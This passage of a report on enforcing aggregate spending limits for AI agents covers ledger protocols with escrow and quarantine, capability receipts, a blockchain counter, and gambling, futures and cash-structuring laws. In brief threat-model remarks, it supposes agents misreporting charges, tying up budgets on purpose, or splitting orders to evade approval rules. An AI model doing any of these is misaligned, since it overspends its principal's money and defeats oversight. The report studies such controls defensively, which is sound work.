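Uneven shares would help if the studio knew where the agent would spend the money. For the meeting room, the studio would have to set aside $310 for one projector merchant, but finding that merchant was part of the agent's job.

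### Escrow and bounded counters

Database designers faced this problem long before AI agents. An online shop may keep copies of its stock count in several data centres so customers everywhere get quick answers. If one item is left and two data centres each sell it, the shop has sold one more item than it has. Software can merge the two counts afterwards, but this doesn't undo the extra sale.

*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) solves this with an older technique called escrow. They treat the gap between a counter's value and its limit as a stock of rights. In their example, a counter stands at 40 and must not fall below 10. That leaves 30 rights, each allowing a subtraction of one, and three data centres get ten each. As long as no data centre uses more rights than it holds, the counter stays at 10 or above.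 They call this a bounded counter, and it can enforce an upper limit in the same way.

Data centres can also transfer rights to each other. Each one calculates its own balance:

rights held = original share + rights received − rights given away − rights used

Suppose a provider using this method starts with $100, is given $40 by another provider and spends $70. It has $70 left. Until the message about the $40 arrives, it will calculate only $30 and might refuse a purchase it could have approved. It can't overspend, though, because it always knows what it has spent and given away.

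Transfers reduce stranded money. In the design, a data centre that is running low requests half the difference between its balance and that of a better-supplied one. If it had $20 left and the other had $100, it would request $40, which would leave both with $60.

Balegas and colleagues tested the method with data centres on both US coasts and in Europe. The counter started at 6,000, and many clients subtracted from it at once. An ordinary replicated counter exceeded its limit even though clients checked the value before subtracting, and the excess grew with the number of clients. The bounded counters never exceeded their limit. Most operations were fast because they didn't need to contact another data centre. Operations were slow when a data centre had to fetch more rights, which happened more often as the counter approached its limit.

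If the connection between data centres breaks, each side can keep using the rights it holds but can't transfer any to the other. *Stingray* (2025) applies bounded counters to balances on a blockchain. If an honest owner's payments total no more than the balance, the computers that validate them will eventually execute them all without a consensus procedure.

Bounded counters don't carry over directly to an agent's purchases. One company usually runs all the data centres that share a counter, whereas an independent merchant has a reason to sell more than its share allows. A permanent failure is also more serious for purchases. Balegas and colleagues point out that the surviving data centres can recover a failed one's rights from their records, but those records may lack its last few operations. If one of those operations was a payment, the money is already spent, and recovering the rights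 would let the agent spend it again.

### Credits, permits and quarantine

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that combines escrow with a record of what each payment did. An issuer signs a grant for the whole budget, such as $500 and five orders, and divides it into credits. Every credit has exactly one owner. When an agent passes credit to a sub-agent in another system, the agent's ledger deducts it before sending it, and nobody can spend it until the recipient accepts. Branches of a task can keep separate ledgers, so each can spend its own credit while the issuer is offline.

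Suppose the studio's agent orders the $310 projector, and delivery could raise the price to $330:

1. The ledger reserves $330. It records the merchant, the order, the maximum charge and a unique key for the purchase.
2. The ledger moves the $330 into quarantine, which holds money for actions whose outcome is uncertain, and signs a dispatch permit for the order. It saves both changes in one step, before it sends anything.
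3. The order and the permit go to a gateway in front of the merchant. The gateway checks the permit before it accepts the order. If the same order arrives again, the gateway returns the earlier result instead of buying a second projector.
4. The gateway sends back a signed receipt for $310. The ledger records $310 as spent and makes the other $20 available again.

These gateways check permits and record outcomes but don't keep the running total, so each provider can have its own.

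The software saves the change to the ledger before sending the purchase order, in case the ledger's computer crashes. A crash between steps 2 and 3 leaves $330 in quarantine even though the agent has bought nothing. If the software did these steps in reverse, a crash could leave a purchase that the ledger never counted. Zhu and Wang accept that money is sometimes left in quarantine to avoid uncounted purchases.

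The ledger settles each action only once. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reserves 1,000 cents and three calls, and a receipt shows that it used 730 cents and one call. The ledger returns 270 cents and two calls. If the same receipt arrives again, nothing changes. If a different receipt for the same action lists a charge of 820 cents, the ledger rejects it and flags it for investigation.

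### The lost reply

In the lost-reply example, workers A and B are allowed one payment each but make three in total, because the coordinator wrongly issues a refund after a timeout. The table compares that refund with what the protocol does.

| Event | With a timeout refund | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| B makes its payment | One payment so far | One payment so far |
| A sends a payment request, and the reply gets lost | A's allowance is in use | A's allowance is in quarantine |
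| The coordinator stops waiting | A's allowance goes to B | A's allowance stays in quarantine while the software asks A's gateway what happened |
| B tries to pay again | B makes a second payment | B has no allowance, so the ledger refuses |
| A's original payment goes through | Three payments on a budget of two | Two payments on a budget of two |

A longer timeout wouldn't solve this, because the coordinator would still be issuing the refund without a reply, and a missing reply doesn't show whether the payment failed or succeeded. The unique key doesn't solve it either, because it only stops A's payment from going through twice. B can still make a different payment with A's allowance.

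Even if the gateway has no record of A's payment, the request could still be on its way. The protocol therefore gives each credit a generation number. Before anyone can reuse A's allowance, the gateway has to install a fence, a rule that makes it reject new requests with the old number. It can then certify that the payment hasn't happened and won't happen later.

A fence can't cancel a request that the gateway has already accepted, so the money for that request stays in quarantine until a receipt arrives. If no evidence arrives, an administrator can declare the money forfeited. Nobody can spend it after that, even if a late receipt shows that the payment was less than the amount reserved.

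### The two conservation equations

Zhu and Wang state the ledger's main rule as an equation:

A + T + R + Q + C + F = B

The example values below are for a moment when the agent has ordered the projector but has no receipt.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Available to spend | $63 |
| T | In transit from one owner to another | $50 for a sub-agent that will buy a lamp |
| R | Reserved for an action that the software hasn't sent | $20 for a cable |
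| Q | Quarantined because the outcome is uncertain | $330 for the projector, its maximum price |
| C | Committed, meaning that a receipt confirms the charge | $37 for models and tools |
| F | Forfeited | $0 |
| B | The budget that the issuer granted | $500 |

If the grant also limits orders or data, the same equation holds separately for each. It holds after every step, including a crash, because the ledger only moves budget from one category to another.

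For this to work, the ledger must track which dollars it moves, not just how many. Suppose two sub-agents report the same $63 credit to a final agent. If the final agent adds the reported balances, it will count $126. The protocol combines credits only after checking that they don't overlap.

A ledger can balance even when the agent has overspent. If the merchant charged for the projector twice, the studio would pay $620 while the ledger showed $310. The paper's second rule, effect conservation, connects the ledger to what actually happened:

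∀ι ∈ Obs, ∃! o : Covered(ι, o)

Exposure_g ≤ B_g

In the first line, ι (the Greek letter iota) is one real event, such as a payment, Obs is the set of events the gateways have recorded, and o is an operation in the ledger. ∀ means "for every", ∈ means "in", and ∃! means "there is exactly one". Covered(ι, o) means that the budget assigned to operation o accounts for event ι. So every recorded event has exactly one operation that covers it. The protocol also prevents one operation from covering two events, which rules out the double charge.

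In the second line, g identifies the original grant and B_g is its budget. Exposure_g is the sum of the charges confirmed by receipts, plus the maximum charges of operations that remain uncertain or that an administrator has written off. In the example, it is $37 + $330 = $367. The projector is counted at its maximum charge until the receipt arrives, so the agent can't use the uncertainty to spend more.

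### Why a broken connection forces a choice

The protocol can't remove the trade-off between shared and divided budgets. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can guarantee both of the following when a connection may break:

- Either of two isolated branches will approve a request to spend the same unallocated unit, using only the information it has.
- The branches will never spend that unit twice.

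Suppose one payment remains in a shared budget and two wallets lose contact with each other. The proof considers three cases:

1. Only the first wallet receives a request. It has to approve, because the guarantee requires it.
2. Only the second wallet receives a request. It has to approve for the same reason.
3. Both wallets receive requests. The first wallet has exactly the same information as in case 1, so it approves. The second has the same information as in case 2, so it approves too. Together they make two payments with a budget for one.

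The argument holds even if nothing crashes, both wallets are honest and the software works correctly. Random decisions don't solve the problem, because if each wallet might approve a request when it alone receives one, both might approve when both receive one.

Preallocation avoids the contradiction by assigning the payment to one wallet before the connection breaks, so the other wallet must refuse it. A shared counter avoids the contradiction by making a wallet wait whenever it can't reach the counter.

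A principal can use both methods for different parts of a budget. The studio could preallocate $40 for model calls and tools, and keep $460 in a shared counter for purchases. Model calls are small and frequent, so checking a distant counter for each one could slow the agent noticeably. A round trip between data centres took roughly 80 to 160 milliseconds in the tests by Balegas and colleagues, a delay that hardly matters for a purchase such as a projector. After the $310 projector, the counter would have $150 left and would reject the $180 screen. The total could never exceed $500, and the split could leave at most $40 unused and unavailable for purchases.

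Zhu and Wang also suggest dividing money according to expected demand and moving it before a planned disconnection. Bad predictions would waste some of the budget but couldn't cause overspending.

### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang checked small versions of the protocol with a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. The main model had two units of budget, two actors and two generations of credit. The checker found 16,592 states, and none broke the rules. A second program, written separately in JavaScript, found the same number of states and no violations. Another model, of splitting and merging credits, had four units of budget and only 21 states.

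They then deliberately weakened the protocol to test whether the checkers would detect the flaws. When the software refunded money after a timeout, both checkers found a failure within a few steps. When it accepted old credit certificates and didn't check for overlaps, a checker found a state in which four units of budget had become eight. The clean results are more convincing because the checkers can detect these mistakes.

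The crash experiments ran the agent's ledger and the provider's gateway as two programs on one computer, each with its own database. Zhu and Wang ran ten scenarios and killed a program nine times in total, at moments such as just before or after it saved a reservation. A separate checker found no violation at any recorded step, but it did detect the overspending when they switched on timeout refunds.

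These results support the design but give little evidence of how it would work across real companies. The experiments involved no real payments, AI models or outside providers. The crash-tested prototype also doesn't transfer credit between ledgers or merge credits, the features separate firms would need most. The evidence for those features is the mathematical proof and the small models. The paper doesn't include the code, so outsiders can't easily repeat the tests. Both authors are affiliated with Accentrust, which develops technology for governing agents.

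### What the guarantee assumes

The proof depends on nine assumptions, several of them demanding. The ledgers, gateways and services that certify outcomes may crash and restart, but they must behave honestly. The agent can be malicious, as long as it can reach providers only through a gateway.

The gateway must also be able to stop a charge from exceeding its reservation. Ordinary card payments don't meet this condition, because the final charge can exceed the approved amount. If a provider reveals the cost only afterwards and can charge any amount, no ledger can guarantee a limit on the real bill.

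How much protection the studio gets therefore depends on what each provider offers:

| What the provider offers | What the protocol can guarantee |
|---|---|
| It rejects duplicate and outdated requests, and it can report reliably what happened to any request | Real charges stay within the limit |
| It issues receipts but can't prevent duplicates | The ledger never refunds an uncertain payment, so some money may stay stuck |
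| Nothing, so the agent reports its own spending | The ledger's figures add up, but they may not match the real charges |

The case in the middle row is a serious problem for ordinary shopping. If a reply from such a merchant gets lost, the studio might have to leave $330 unused indefinitely, or find out by phone whether the order went through and treat the answer as authoritative evidence. A compromised agent could also tie up the budget on purpose by leaving many payments unresolved. The conservation equations don't prevent this, so Zhu and Wang recommend limiting how much each sub-agent can reserve.

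The guarantee also applies only to each grant separately. If the studio accidentally issues two $500 grants for the same meeting room, the agent can spend $1,000 and both equations will still hold.

### Schrock's single store

Schrock's Bounded Capability Receipts draft takes the shared-counter approach. A signed receipt states what the agent may do and sets its budget, and one database, which the draft calls the capability store, keeps the total. The store calculates the remaining budget with a simple formula, given in the Schrock draft of August 2026:

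remaining = total − consumed − reserved

In the August version, Schrock called the procedure reserve-execute-commit. The store reserved the money, the software carried out the action, and the store recorded the money as consumed. By September, Schrock had changed this to reserve-admit-reconcile, in which the store records the money as consumed just before the request goes to the provider.

Suppose the agent has used $320 of its $500 and wants to place a $100 order:

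1. **Reserve.** The store checks that $100 is available and reserves it in the same step. The remaining budget falls from $180 to $80. The store also sets a deadline for sending the order.
2. **Admit.** Just before the order goes out, the store checks that the deadline hasn't passed and that nobody has revoked the agent's permission. It then moves the $100 from reserved to consumed.
3. **Reconcile.** Afterwards, the software records whether the action took place or the outcome is unknown. The $100 stays consumed in both cases.

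The change makes it easier to recover from a crash. If the deadline passes and the store has no record of admitting the order, the order was never sent and never can be, so the store can safely return the $100. This timeout is safe because it applies before the request leaves, unlike the coordinator's timeout in the lost-reply example, which came afterward, when nobody could tell whether the payment had happened.

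The simpler accounting can overstate spending because its final step records the outcome but not the actual charge. If an agent reserves $3 for a model call that costs $1, the whole $3 counts as used. Zhu and Wang's protocol would return the other $2 once it had a receipt.

The September version also adds an optional emergency freeze. If the studio freezes spending before the store admits an order, the order can't go out and the store releases its reservation. A later freeze can't recall the order.

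When an agent uses several providers or payment systems, the draft requires all of them to use the same store. Otherwise, the principal must describe the limit as applying to each one separately. Exchanging spending records later doesn't satisfy this rule, because by then the agent may already have overspent. If two stores each accept the same $500 receipt, the agent could spend $1,000. The tests Schrock reported in August included a deliberate example of this failure.

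Schrock leaves the choice of store to whoever relies on the receipt. If an agent shops widely, unrelated merchants would have to agree on one store and check it before each sale. No such agreement exists, and the draft is at an early stage. Schrock last updated it on 9 September 2026 as an individual submission, without the endorsement of an IETF working group. The August version reported tests by the same team but no independent implementation or production use.

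### A counter on a blockchain

A public blockchain could provide a shared counter that no single merchant or wallet has to run. *ERC-8312* proposes one for Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs called smart contracts. The counter, which the proposal calls a cursor, records how much of a mandate an agent has used, and any smart contract can read it. For a budget, the main rule is that spending must not exceed the cap.

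A reference implementation described in the *ERC-8312* discussion shows why the agent's payments have to update the counter. In its example, two actions each need 100 units under a cap of 150. If the system checks only past spending, both can pass, as with the two wallets. With the cursor, the first action writes a reservation and the blockchain rejects the second action. The developer demonstrated the rejection on a public test network.

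Building the implementation also exposed ways to cheat. If anyone could cancel a reservation, an accomplice could cancel one while its payment was in progress, and the agent could then use the same budget again. The proposal now lets only the party that made a reservation confirm or cancel it. The implementation reads each amount from the agreed job, because an agent that supplied its own figure could report $1 and spend $100.

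Someone who wants to harm the principal could increase the count without buying anything, until the agent had no budget left. Contributors to the *ERC-8312* discussion concluded that every increase should require evidence that the enforcement system accepts.

One contributor suggested copying the budget record each time a workflow moved to a new stage. The proposal's author, who posts as blockbird, pointed out that two branches running at the same time would each inherit the full remaining amount and could together exceed the limit.

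Another developer built a demonstration in which an agent moves investments between funds. The agent may move 8,000 units in total, has already moved 7,700, and proposes to move another 500. The proposal meets the rules on approved funds, yield and risk, but the system rejects it because only 300 units remain under the limit.

However, the cursor only counts. *ERC-8312* states that the principal's own key could bypass the limit unless something else enforces it. This could be a vault that holds the money and pays out only after updating the cursor, or a module that every transaction from the account must pass through. In the investment demonstration, a separate contract holds the portfolio and enforces the limit.

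A participant in the *ERC-8312* discussion objected that regulators of some assets would accept enforcement only in the code that transfers them. *ERC-8312* by design does not specify how limits are enforced, so two systems could use the same counter and offer very different protection.

A vault could control the payments the studio's agent makes on the blockchain, but it couldn't stop a model provider from sending a monthly bill or a merchant from charging an ordinary card. Those firms would have to check the cursor themselves before accepting each request, and a merchant that skipped the check would make more sales.

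## Laws that already make separate firms enforce one total

A law can remove that advantage by making every competitor run the same check. Germany does this for online gambling, where a player's deposits at all licensed operators count towards one monthly limit. US futures regulators add up a trader's positions at different brokers, but only after the trades. Each US bank counts its own customers' cash transactions, and nobody routinely combines the banks' totals, so the law makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report.

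### One deposit limit for every gambling site

By default, a player in Germany can deposit at most €1,000 a month across all licensed online gambling operators. The limit comes from a 2021 treaty between the country's 16 states. It was still €1,000 on 1 July 2026, according to Recht Sachsen's *Glücksspielstaatsvertrag 2021* (2026). Players must have a limit to play, but they can choose a lower one.

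The gambling regulator, known as the GGL, runs a central limit file that keeps each player's running total. The treaty text in Gesetze Bayern's *GlüStV 2021* sets out how the file handles a deposit. Suppose a player has already deposited €700 this month at other sites and asks a betting site to accept €400:

1. The player confirms the deposit. The operator may not contact the file before this.
2. The operator sends the file the amount and the data that identify the player.
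3. The file finds that the total would be €1,100. It replies that the deposit would exceed the limit and that €300 remains.
4. The operator has to refuse the €400. It may tell the player about the remaining €300.
5. If the player then requests €300, the file approves the deposit and records it as made.

The file records a deposit when approving it, before the operator finishes the transaction. As long as the file handles requests one at a time, two sites can't both accept the player's last €300, which is the error that occurred with the two wallets.

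The limit applies to deposits, not bets. Once the €300 has reached the betting site, the player can stake it and any winnings without the site checking the limit file again. In effect, each deposit allocates part of the player's budget to one operator in advance. Checking only deposits keeps the load on the file low, because a player may place hundreds of bets from one deposit.

The total counts only deposits, so withdrawals don't restore any of the limit. Someone who deposits €1,000 and withdraws €800 the next day has to wait until the next month to deposit again. The total resets each calendar month, so, as with a daily cap, someone can deposit the full limit just before midnight at the reset and again just after.

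A player can lower the limit immediately, but an increase takes seven days. The delay protects people who want to raise their limit during a losing streak. A similar delay could protect a principal whose agent has talked them into a larger budget.

### Matching one player's accounts

The file can add up a player's deposits only if it can match accounts at different operators to the same person. Under the treaty, a new player must give their name, birth name, date and place of birth, and address, and the operator must verify these details. A player can have only one account at each operator. Deposits have to come from a payment account in the player's own name, and players can't transfer money between gambling accounts, as Recht Sachsen sets out. A player who has reached the limit therefore can't deposit more with a friend's card, although the friend could still place the bet.

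Operators can let people play for up to 72 hours before verifying them, with deposits of up to €100 and no withdrawals. This is similar to giving unidentified agents a small allowance, except that gamblers must eventually identify themselves to collect winnings.

The file matches players without keeping their names, as Buchholz (2022) explains in *Zum Erlaubnisverfahren virtuelles Automatenspiel (Teil 1) und zu den Zentraldateien*. The operator sends the player's details once, at registration, and the file converts them into a pseudonym and deletes the originals. From then on, each operator uses its own customer number for the player, and the file links these numbers to a single pseudonym. Operators can't look up a player's limit, and they learn how much of it remains only when a deposit would exceed it.

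### Who can raise the limit

An operator can raise a player's limit above €1,000 if its licence allows this, and the new limit then applies across all operators. GGL's *Häufig gestellte Fragen zu den Anforderungen bei der Festsetzung eines abweichenden Höchstbetrages* (2025) describes separate conditions for limits above €1,000 and above €10,000. It also restricts how far other operators can rely on the first operator's decision. If one site raises a player's limit to €10,000, a second site can accept only up to €1,000 a month from that player until it has applied the conditions for a raised limit itself.

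The evidence players must provide has caused a long dispute. SBC News' *German probe calls for GlüNeuRStv intervention on soft credit checks* (2025) reports that a court settlement in November 2022 let operators use a credit check called Schufa-G. By March 2025, about 300,000 players, roughly 6% of those registered, had limits above €1,000. A senator in the state of Bremen called Schufa-G a "bogus credit check", and a regional court held that it doesn't prove a player's financial circumstances. The sports betting association replied that the check keeps over-indebted people from gambling, and that gambling law doesn't define how players should prove what they can afford.

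The critics have the better argument, because a good credit score shows that someone has paid past bills but doesn't show that they can afford to lose €10,000 a month. The states' expert advisory board made much the same point in an interim evaluation published by IM NRW, the interior ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia. SBC News' *GGL plans for LUGAS expansion as lead evidence provider of German gambling* (July 2026) described a stricter process, in which customers need detailed proof of where their money comes from to deposit up to €10,000.

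The operators also have a conflict of interest, because they assess whether a customer may deposit more and they earn money if they approve it. A model provider or merchant that could raise an agent's aggregate limit would have the same conflict.

### What happened when the file went down

On Saturday 15 March 2025, the central system failed for almost ten hours. According to SBC News' *German bookmakers angered by 10-hour sports betting outage* (2025), licensed operators couldn't accept deposits or register new customers during that time. Focus Gaming News' *Gambling operators call for answers after German sports betting black out* reports that the failure affected every licensed operator. Players who already had money in their accounts could still bet.

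The treaty's section on the limit file has no special rule for outages. But it requires operators to consult the file before completing any deposit, so an operator that can't reach the file can't lawfully complete one. Operators must log these failed requests, and LUGAS's *Technische Richtlinie Safe-Server* (2022), the guideline for the operators' own logs, has a specific code for them. Operators must also log deposits that the file blocked.

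Refusing deposits kept the limit intact, but only at licensed sites. The outage fell on a day of top-division football, and the betting association complained that unlicensed sites would readily have accepted the customers. The association asked for round-the-clock technical support, which it had wanted for years. A country that checked all its agents' purchases against one central counter would risk a much larger stoppage, though preallocated budgets would let some spending continue, just as players could still bet with their existing balances.

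### Late connections and unlicensed sites

The German system took almost two years to work as intended, even though operators needed licences and the law required them to connect. The file was ready on 1 July 2021, but only 11 operators were using it by March 2022, according to Buchholz. Sports betting companies objected on data protection grounds and challenged the requirement in court. In May 2022 the authorities set the companies a deadline and warned them that their reliability as licence holders would be reassessed. The companies connected between July and December.

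Even then, most of them didn't report their customers' raised limits, although this became mandatory in January 2023. They started after the GGL intervened that May, according to IM NRW. A separate system for inspecting operators' logs wasn't fully running by the end of November 2023, so for more than two years the regulator had no complete automated way to check operators' compliance.

The system processed data from more than 60 operators and about five million players in 2025, SBC News reports. This is good evidence that competing firms can share a running total, but it does not show that the limit reduces gambling harm. The interim evaluation found the period too short for firm conclusions, and the advisory board pointed to research suggesting that €1,000 is far too high because people with gambling disorders typically spend much less.

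The file also can't count deposits at unlicensed sites. If a player deposits €1,000 at licensed sites and €500 at an illegal one, the file still shows €1,000. How often this happens is disputed:

- SBC News reports that several organisations have put licensed sites' share of online gambling below 50%.
- The GGL's own black-market study found structural weaknesses in the treaty that affect how many people use licensed sites, according to SBC News (2026).
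- SoloAzar's *GGL Chief Defends 2021 Gambling Treaty at University of Hohenheim Symposium* (2026) reports that the regulator sees strong use of licensed sites and stable player behaviour. A full evaluation is due at the end of 2026.

The betting companies have an interest in blaming the rules, and the regulator in defending them. None of these claims separates the effect of the deposit limit from the effects of Germany's restrictions on stakes, games and advertising. Forschungsstelle Glücksspiel's *Newsletter August 2026* (2026) reports that the maximum stake on online slot machines rose from €1 to €5 on 1 July 2026. This change may make the effects even harder to separate.

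### Joining a trader's accounts at different brokers

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as corn, at a fixed price on a later date. A trader who holds enough contracts can distort the price, so the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), limits how many one person can hold in certain markets. The limits it adopted in October 2020 allow a speculator at most 1,200 corn contracts, or six million bushels, as delivery approaches.

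Suppose a trader holds 700 of these contracts at one broker and 600 at another. Each broker's record is well below 1,200, but the total is 1,300. The CFTC finds the excess through large-trader reports, which Parts 15 to 18 of its rules govern:

1. At the end of the day, each broker checks whether any customer has reached the reporting level, which for corn is 250 contracts in one delivery month.
2. The broker sends the CFTC those customers' positions by the next business day. Once a customer reaches the level in one month, the report covers all of that customer's corn contracts at the broker.
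3. When an account first becomes reportable, the broker files Form 102, which identifies the people who own and control it.
4. The CFTC can require the trader to file Form 40, which asks for more detail about related accounts and businesses.
5. CFTC staff use this information to join the accounts at different brokers and add up the positions.

Neither broker needs to communicate with the other or know the trader's total. The CFTC has said the reported positions usually cover 70% to 90% of all open contracts in a market.

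The daily reports alone would miss a trader who exceeds the limit by holding positions below the reporting level at several brokers. For example, 249 corn contracts at each of five brokers total 1,245, but none of the five positions is large enough to trigger a report. Exchanges may notice from their own trading records, and the CFTC can demand more information. The reports also show positions at the close, so they can miss someone who goes over the limit in the morning and sells the excess by the afternoon, even though the limit applies all day.

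### The ownership and control tests

Deciding which accounts belong together is harder than adding them up. Under Regulation 150.4, a person generally has to count every position whose trading they control and every position in an account or company of which they own at least 10%. These positions count in full, not in proportion to the stake, so a trader who holds 500 contracts and owns 10% of a company that holds 800 has a total of 1,300.

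This can be unfair to an investor who has no influence over the company, so the regulation has exemptions. The investor and the company can count their positions separately if they make trading decisions independently, don't know about each other's decisions, and have written procedures to keep it that way. They also can't share the employees who control trading. These conditions are meant to prevent two companies with the same owner from sharing a strategy while each claims its own limit.

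Two other rules are relevant to agents. If people trade under an agreement, even an unspoken one, the law treats their positions as one person's. Anyone who holds or controls positions in several accounts with substantially identical strategies must also add them together, even if their stake is below 10%. This rule would suit a principal who runs the same agent through several companies.

In *CFTC v. Hunt* (1979), a federal appeals court applied the agreement rule to members of the Hunt family. Two brothers, several of their children and a family company had each bought soybean futures. The limit was three million bushels per person, and together they held more than 20 million. The court agreed that they had broken the limit by acting together. The regulator had seen the positions while the family still held them, but it had to sue to prove the agreement.

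Late detection is tolerable here partly because the trader can reduce an excessive position. An exchange can order the trader to sell, and the CFTC can seek penalties. Brokers can also reject orders in advance, and Regulation 1.73 requires those that clear trades to set risk limits for each customer and screen orders automatically. However, those limits cover only the customer's account at that broker, like per-provider caps on an agent. Companies that use futures to offset genuine commercial risks can qualify for exemptions from position limits, so the CFTC sometimes has to examine why someone traded as well as how much.

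### Cash reports and the ban on splitting

Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, a bank has to file a report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. Unlike the German and futures limits, $10,000 isn't a maximum. A customer can legally deposit $50,000, and the bank has up to 15 days afterward to file the report.

Each bank adds up transactions across its own branches. If a customer deposits $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another on the same day, and the bank knows that both are for the same person, it has to report $11,000. The bank counts deposits and withdrawals separately, so $6,000 in and $6,000 out wouldn't require a report. It also has to verify the identity of the person who brings the cash and record whose money it is.

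Each bank applies the $10,000 cash-reporting threshold only to its own transactions, so someone can deposit $9,000 at each of four banks, $36,000 in total, without any of them having to file a report. Section 5324 of Title 31 makes it a crime, called structuring, to arrange cash transactions to evade the reporting rules, whether at one bank or several. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison, and ten in aggravated cases.

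*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) shows how a person can split a transaction across firms to avoid a reporting threshold. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it would have to report a cash payment over $10,000, but could take a cashier's cheque without a report. With the casino's help, he went to different local banks and bought cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government hadn't proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the person meant to evade a report.

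Banks have ways to notice splitting. They must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, which can include suspected structuring. The Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, receives the reports from all banks and can make banks search their records for a named suspect. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act also lets banks share information about suspected money laundering with each other and protects them from lawsuits for doing so, but it doesn't require them to share. These measures all start with a suspicion, so if each of the four banks sees one ordinary-looking $9,000 deposit, there may be nothing to search for or share.

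A ban on splitting could cover the employee who splits an order to avoid the studio's approval rule. It wouldn't apply to a retry loop, which involves no intent to avoid the rule. It is less clear what should happen if the agent itself split the order because that was the quickest way to finish the task.

### The three designs compared

| | German gambling deposits | US futures positions | US cash transactions |
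|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before each deposit | From daily reports, after the trades | Within 15 days of a large transaction |
| Who adds up across firms | The central limit file | The CFTC | Nobody routinely |
| Identity checks | Operators verify the player, and the file links the accounts | Brokers identify owners and controllers, and the CFTC links related accounts | Each bank identifies the customer and whoever brings the cash |
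| Who can refuse | The operator, which must refuse any deposit over the limit | Brokers can refuse under their own risk limits, but the CFTC acts later | A bank can decline business, but the threshold doesn't require it to |
| Coverage | Licensed online gambling, except some lotteries | Markets with limits, and positions large enough to report | Cash at US financial firms |
| Cost | Operators pay to connect and to use the file, and an outage stops deposits | Daily reports from brokers, and staff to untangle ownership | About 20.8 million reports in the 2023 financial year, by FinCEN's count |

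Only the German design can stop someone from exceeding a total that covers several firms. It requires a verified identity for every player and a file that every operator can access. The futures design places less burden on ordinary customers, because most of them never reach the reporting level, but somebody has to study the ownership of the large ones. The cash rules are the easiest to run without a shared system, since each bank needs only its own records, but they produce millions of reports on lawful transactions and can miss a careful person who uses several banks.

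### Where the comparison with agents fails

Agents act much faster than gamblers or people carrying cash. An agent that places a $100 order every five seconds would reach a $500 limit 20 seconds after its first order. A report the next morning would help establish what happened, but it couldn't prevent the sixth order. A futures trader can undo an excess, but an agent can't always do so, especially if it has disclosed data.

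A check before each request would be fast enough in principle, but agents can make thousands of requests that cost a fraction of a cent each. Germany avoids this problem in gambling by checking deposits rather than individual bets. A similar system for agents could check the shared total only when an agent buys prepaid credit from a model provider or tool server. It would still not cover free actions or data access.

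Some of Germany's protections are also better suited to people than to agents, which can act much faster. The treaty prohibits gambling at two online operators at once and requires players to wait five minutes before switching between them. These rules are a minor inconvenience for a gambler, but an agent may need to use a search service, a price database and a delivery service within the same second.

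Borders are a bigger problem. A German player has to look for an unlicensed site and usually knows that it is outside the system. An agent could switch to a foreign tool server because it was cheaper, and its principal might never notice that the shared total no longer covered part of the work. The four US banks in the example answer to the same regulator, but an agent's providers may be in four countries.

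Finally, gambling operators, futures brokers and banks are all regulated, so their regulators know who they are and can punish them for ignoring the rules. Under the German treaty, the GGL can suspend a licence for three months, shorten its term by a quarter or revoke it, according to Recht Sachsen. Even the threat of a reassessment helped make the betting companies connect. By contrast, anyone can start a tool server, and a shop doesn't need a special licence to sell a projector to an agent. Proposals to give AI providers similar duties therefore have to define who would be covered.

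A law could begin with the firms that move money, because they are already regulated. In the studio's case, payment firms and card issuers could check a shared total before approving the purchases of the projector and the screen, but they couldn't check it before the agent ran up model and tool charges that are billed later.

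## What a record-sharing rule for AI agents would need to specify

A payment firm that checked a shared total could refuse the $180 screen only if it knew that the design studio also owed $37 for models and tools. Model providers and tool servers would therefore have to report their charges too. Researchers and legislators have proposed logs, identifiers and registries for AI agents, but the main proposals would not require these firms to add up one agent's spending across all of them.

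### Proposals so far

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues discuss most of the parts a record-sharing rule would need. Deployers and tool providers would log what agents do, and investigators could combine the logs, for example when one agent continues another's work. Deployers could also watch in real time for breaches of clear rules, including usage caps for a particular user or agent. Tool providers could refuse any agent without an identifier, and a bank might accept only agents from deployers it trusts.

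Chan and colleagues also imagine a system that tracks groups of agents and issues an alert when their combined activity passes a threshold. They don't specify who would run it, and they ask for more research on all these measures before anyone makes them compulsory.

Chan later suggested, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, pooling anonymised data on agents' behaviour from different companies to look for signs of large-scale failures. A US council of financial regulators does something similar for risks to the financial system. Pooled data might show that agents were suddenly buying a lot of projectors, but not that the studio's agent had spent $527, because nobody could tell which charges were the studio's.

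Two proposals from 2026 involve more compulsion. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) argues that every agent on a hosting platform should have a log that nobody can alter and a way to pass decisions to a person, but each platform would keep its own logs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an "enforcement fabric" that would connect the conduct of different agents and attribute it to registered principals. This is closer to an aggregate limit because it starts from a known principal, but it is meant to detect coordination between agents, which doesn't require a check before each purchase.

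In the US, the *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, would give users of large online platforms the right to appoint an agent to shop and manage their accounts. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), companies that offer these agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, keep real-time records of what the agents do, and show those records to the user. A summary from Warner's office (2026) adds that agents would have to make clear to other websites that they have valid authorisation.

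A user with agents from two companies would still have two partial records. The companies couldn't act against a user's directions, so ignoring a $500 limit would arguably break the law. But only the company that offers the agent would have to keep records, so the model providers and merchants behind the agent wouldn't have to report their own charges.

### What current rules require

Neither the EU's AI Act nor Singapore's guidance on agents requires anyone to keep a running total across providers.

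The AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models or AI systems, and on "deployers", its term for organisations that use a system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that many firms that supply agents' tools fit none of these roles. For these firms, the Act relies mainly on their contracts with the companies that build high-risk systems. The studio's search service would therefore have no duty under the Act to report what the agent spent.

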